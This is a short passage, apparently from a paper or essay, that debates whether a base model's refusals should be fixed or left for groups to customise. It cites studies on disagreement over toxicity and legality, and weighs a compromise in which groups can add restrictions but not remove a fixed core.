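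The objection is that protected behaviour, such as a base model's refusals, also reflects the preferences of its developer and raters, so preventing groups from changing it imposes those judgements on everyone. People also disagree about what counts as safe. In Ali and colleagues' study, men and women rated the toxicity of the same answers differently, and Peng and colleagues note that content legal in one country may be illegal in another.

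One compromise is to fix only a few restrictions and let each group or operator add others but not remove the fixed ones. This still favours cautious groups over permissive ones, because groups can only make the model stricter. That seems acceptable for help with weapons or serious violence, where a dangerous answer can harm people outside the group. It is much harder to justify for rude language, sex or religion, where the fixed rule may mainly reflect the developer's culture.
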